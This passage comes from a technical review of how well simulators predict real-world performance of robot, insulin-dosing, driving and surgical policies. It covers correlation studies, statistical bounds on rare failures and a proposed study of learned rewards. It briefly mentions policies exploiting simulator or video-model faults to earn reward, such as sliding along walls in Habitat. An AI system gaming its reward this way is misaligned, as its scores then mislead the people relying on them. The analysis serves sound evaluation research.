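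With reconstruction alone, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. Brief extra training on simulated recordings from other scenes raised it, but too much of this training lowered it again. Jain and colleagues traced most of the gap to the images. A policy's performance fell by about 25% with simulated images and real arm movement, but did not drop with real images and simulated movement. That test covered one policy and three tasks with solid objects. Walker and the simulated insulin patient supply measurements instead of images, so errors in their dynamics probably matter more.

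*DREAM* (2026) also tests policies in reconstructed scenes, while *WorldComposer* (2026) uses scenes that resemble the real ones but are not exact copies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares results from a large collection of simulated environments with published results from real-world tests.

Other teams use learned simulators that generate video of what would happen after a robot's actions. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Yin, Mei and colleagues trained a video model on recordings of a robot playing with objects unsupervised (*PlayWorld*, 2026). Tu, Wang and colleagues trained theirs partly on videos of human hands (*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2026).

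| Study | Simulator | Extent of the test | Agreement with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | reconstructed scenes | 4 or 5 policies, each with 20 real trials in 6 scenes | r = 0.9 on average |
| *DREAM* | reconstructed scenes | 3 types of policy, 2 tasks | r = 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV = 0 |
| *WorldComposer* | similar scenes | 4 policies, 3 tasks | r = 0.91 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | general collection | 752 real picking tasks | r = 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
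| Choromanski and colleagues | learned | 8 policies, over 1,600 real trials | r = 0.86 for one policy under four kinds of change |
| Yin and colleagues | learned | 20 real trials per policy | r = 0.88 |
| Tu and colleagues | learned | 6 policies, 540 evaluations | r = 0.983, MMRV = 0.002 |

These are strong results, and the learned simulators have improved quickly. In 2025, Jain and colleagues measured an MMRV of 0.22 for a learned simulator whose generated objects behaved strangely when the robot arm touched them.

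*DREAM* ranked the policies in the correct order, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. Choromanski and colleagues also found that predicted success rates were too low. By contrast, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, found that learned simulators often overestimate success because the generated video looks plausible even when the policy acts badly. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators tested made the tasks too easy. An engineer therefore needs to know which way a particular simulator errs before applying a standard correction.

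The optimism probably comes from the training data. Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, so they contain few slips or missed grasps. Yin and colleagues let their robot play to record such events. Tu and colleagues altered the actions in successful recordings and trained the simulator to generate plausible failures, without any video of real failures.

A simulator can even rank policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some learned simulators reversed the real-world ranking of two well-known robot policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the generated video.

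High correlations for policies that learned by imitation may overstate how well the same simulator would rank policies trained in it on a learned reward. The policies tested in SIMPLER and PolaRiS had learned mainly by imitating recordings from real robots, so they had little opportunity to learn to exploit a simulator's faults. Reinforcement learning inside a simulator favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward there, even if it exploits a fault, as sliding along walls did in Habitat.

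### Glucose, driving and surgery

In medicine, researchers usually check whether simulated patients respond like real ones. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted an early version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. In 2014, Visentin and colleagues compared glucose traces from a later version with those of 24 patients in a clinical trial and found that they matched well.

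This is good evidence for the simulated dynamics under ordinary treatment. But it doesn't show that several controllers would rank the same way in patients as in the simulator, because that would require testing all of them in both. A policy trained on a faulty reward might also give doses that no doctor in the trial would have allowed, and the traces don't show how patients respond to such doses.

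For driving, most published comparisons compare one kind of computer test with another. An *open-loop* test measures how far a planned path departs from the one a human driver took. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner's decisions determine where the car goes next. Codevilla and colleagues showed in 2018 that two driving models with the same error on recorded data can perform very differently in a simulator. Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that the two kinds of test favour different planners. NavSim, the benchmark that Li, Ren and colleagues used for their preference-tuned planner, falls between the two. It simulates a few seconds of the planned path, but other traffic does not react to the car. Its developers found that its score agrees better with closed-loop results than distance from the human path does. Those closed-loop results also come from a simulator, so they do not establish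 that the score agrees with driving on a road.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* follows the robotics design more closely, since it runs the same surgical policies in the simulator and on the real robot. Its success rate measures task completion, but a safety test would also have to record any damage done during the task and check whether the simulator predicts damage as well as it predicts completion.

### Counting rare failures

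The robotics studies mostly compare policies whose success rates differ by tens of percentage points. With 20 trials each, a policy that fails once in 100 attempts and one that fails once in 10,000 would usually both score 100%, even though the difference could determine whether a machine is fit for use near people.

If a policy fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

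$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Fifty episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6%, or about one in 17. To show that the rate is at most one in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in total. The Habitat robot took six minutes per run, so 30,000 runs would take 3,000 hours.

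Road deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble later use. Suppose a car completes 30,000 test trips without a crash, and 300 of them are in snow. The overall bound is one crash in 10,000 trips, but the bound for snow alone is 3/300, or 1%. If half of winter trips are in snow, the winter crash rate could still be about 0.5% from snow alone, which is 50 times the original bound. If the tests included no snow, they set no limit on how often the car crashes in snow.

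Further training can change what a policy does in any state, so trials of the old version without failure set no bound on the new version's failure rate. Choosing the best of several policies also weakens the evidence. A policy that fails in 6% of episodes has a 4.5% chance of completing 50 episodes without failure. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%.

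Researchers can run 30,000 simulated trials, but these limit the failure rate only in the simulator. Moving from the simulator to the robot also changes the distribution. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a small number of matched trials in simulation and on the robot, then uses the average difference between them to correct the result of many additional simulated trials. For example, if 60 matched trials succeed 90% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot, and further simulated trials succeed 88% of the time, the corrected estimate is 68%.

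The method gives a valid confidence interval even when the simulator is poor, but the matched trials limit how narrow the interval can become, because more simulation cannot remove the uncertainty about the difference between simulated and real results. Sixty matched trials are far too few to detect a kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 real trials and never in the simulator.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving their absence. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and tested a policy in them. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a block quickly, and closed a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when asked to close the laptop. The researchers then staged these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. One confirmed case shows that a policy needs more work, although it doesn't show how often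 the problem would occur.

### Testing learned rewards in the same way

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether simulated scores for preference-learned rewards predict how those rewards perform on a real machine. The closest evidence concerns the policies trained with such rewards. One can calculate a correlation of 0.87 and an MMRV of 0.05 between simulated and real success rates for the six preference methods in *SENIOR*, averaged over its four tasks. The correlation is respectable but depends heavily on the winning method, and falls to 0.69 without it. With only six methods, the approximate 95% interval around 0.87 runs from 0.20 to 0.99.

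A better study could train six methods five times each in a matched simulator, with half the runs using people's answers and half using a simulated teacher's. It would test all 30 policies on the robot, rather than only the best one per method as in *SENIOR*, and run each 50 times from the same starting positions as in simulation. This would take 1,500 real trials, slightly fewer than Choromanski and colleagues ran. People who did not know which method had produced a policy would judge success and count unsafe events. Averaging each method's runs would show whether the methods rank the same on the robot as in simulation, and the 30 individual results would show whether a policy's simulated score predicts its real one. Comparison with policies trained on the true reward and on a constant reward would show how much the learned rewards contributed.

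The rewards need a separate test. The researchers could record varied behaviour on the robot, including failures, and ask people to rank it. They could then compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between that ranking and each learned reward to check whether the reward still matches people's judgement. Next, they could freeze each reward and use it to train new policies, either on the robot or in a simulator corrected with the robot's recordings. This would show whether the rewards that scored best in the original simulator again produce the best behaviour.

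In a safety-critical domain, this study would first need a harmless substitute for the real task, such as driving a slow vehicle among foam obstacles. The study's results would apply to the real task only to the extent that failures in the substitute resemble the real task's dangerous failures.
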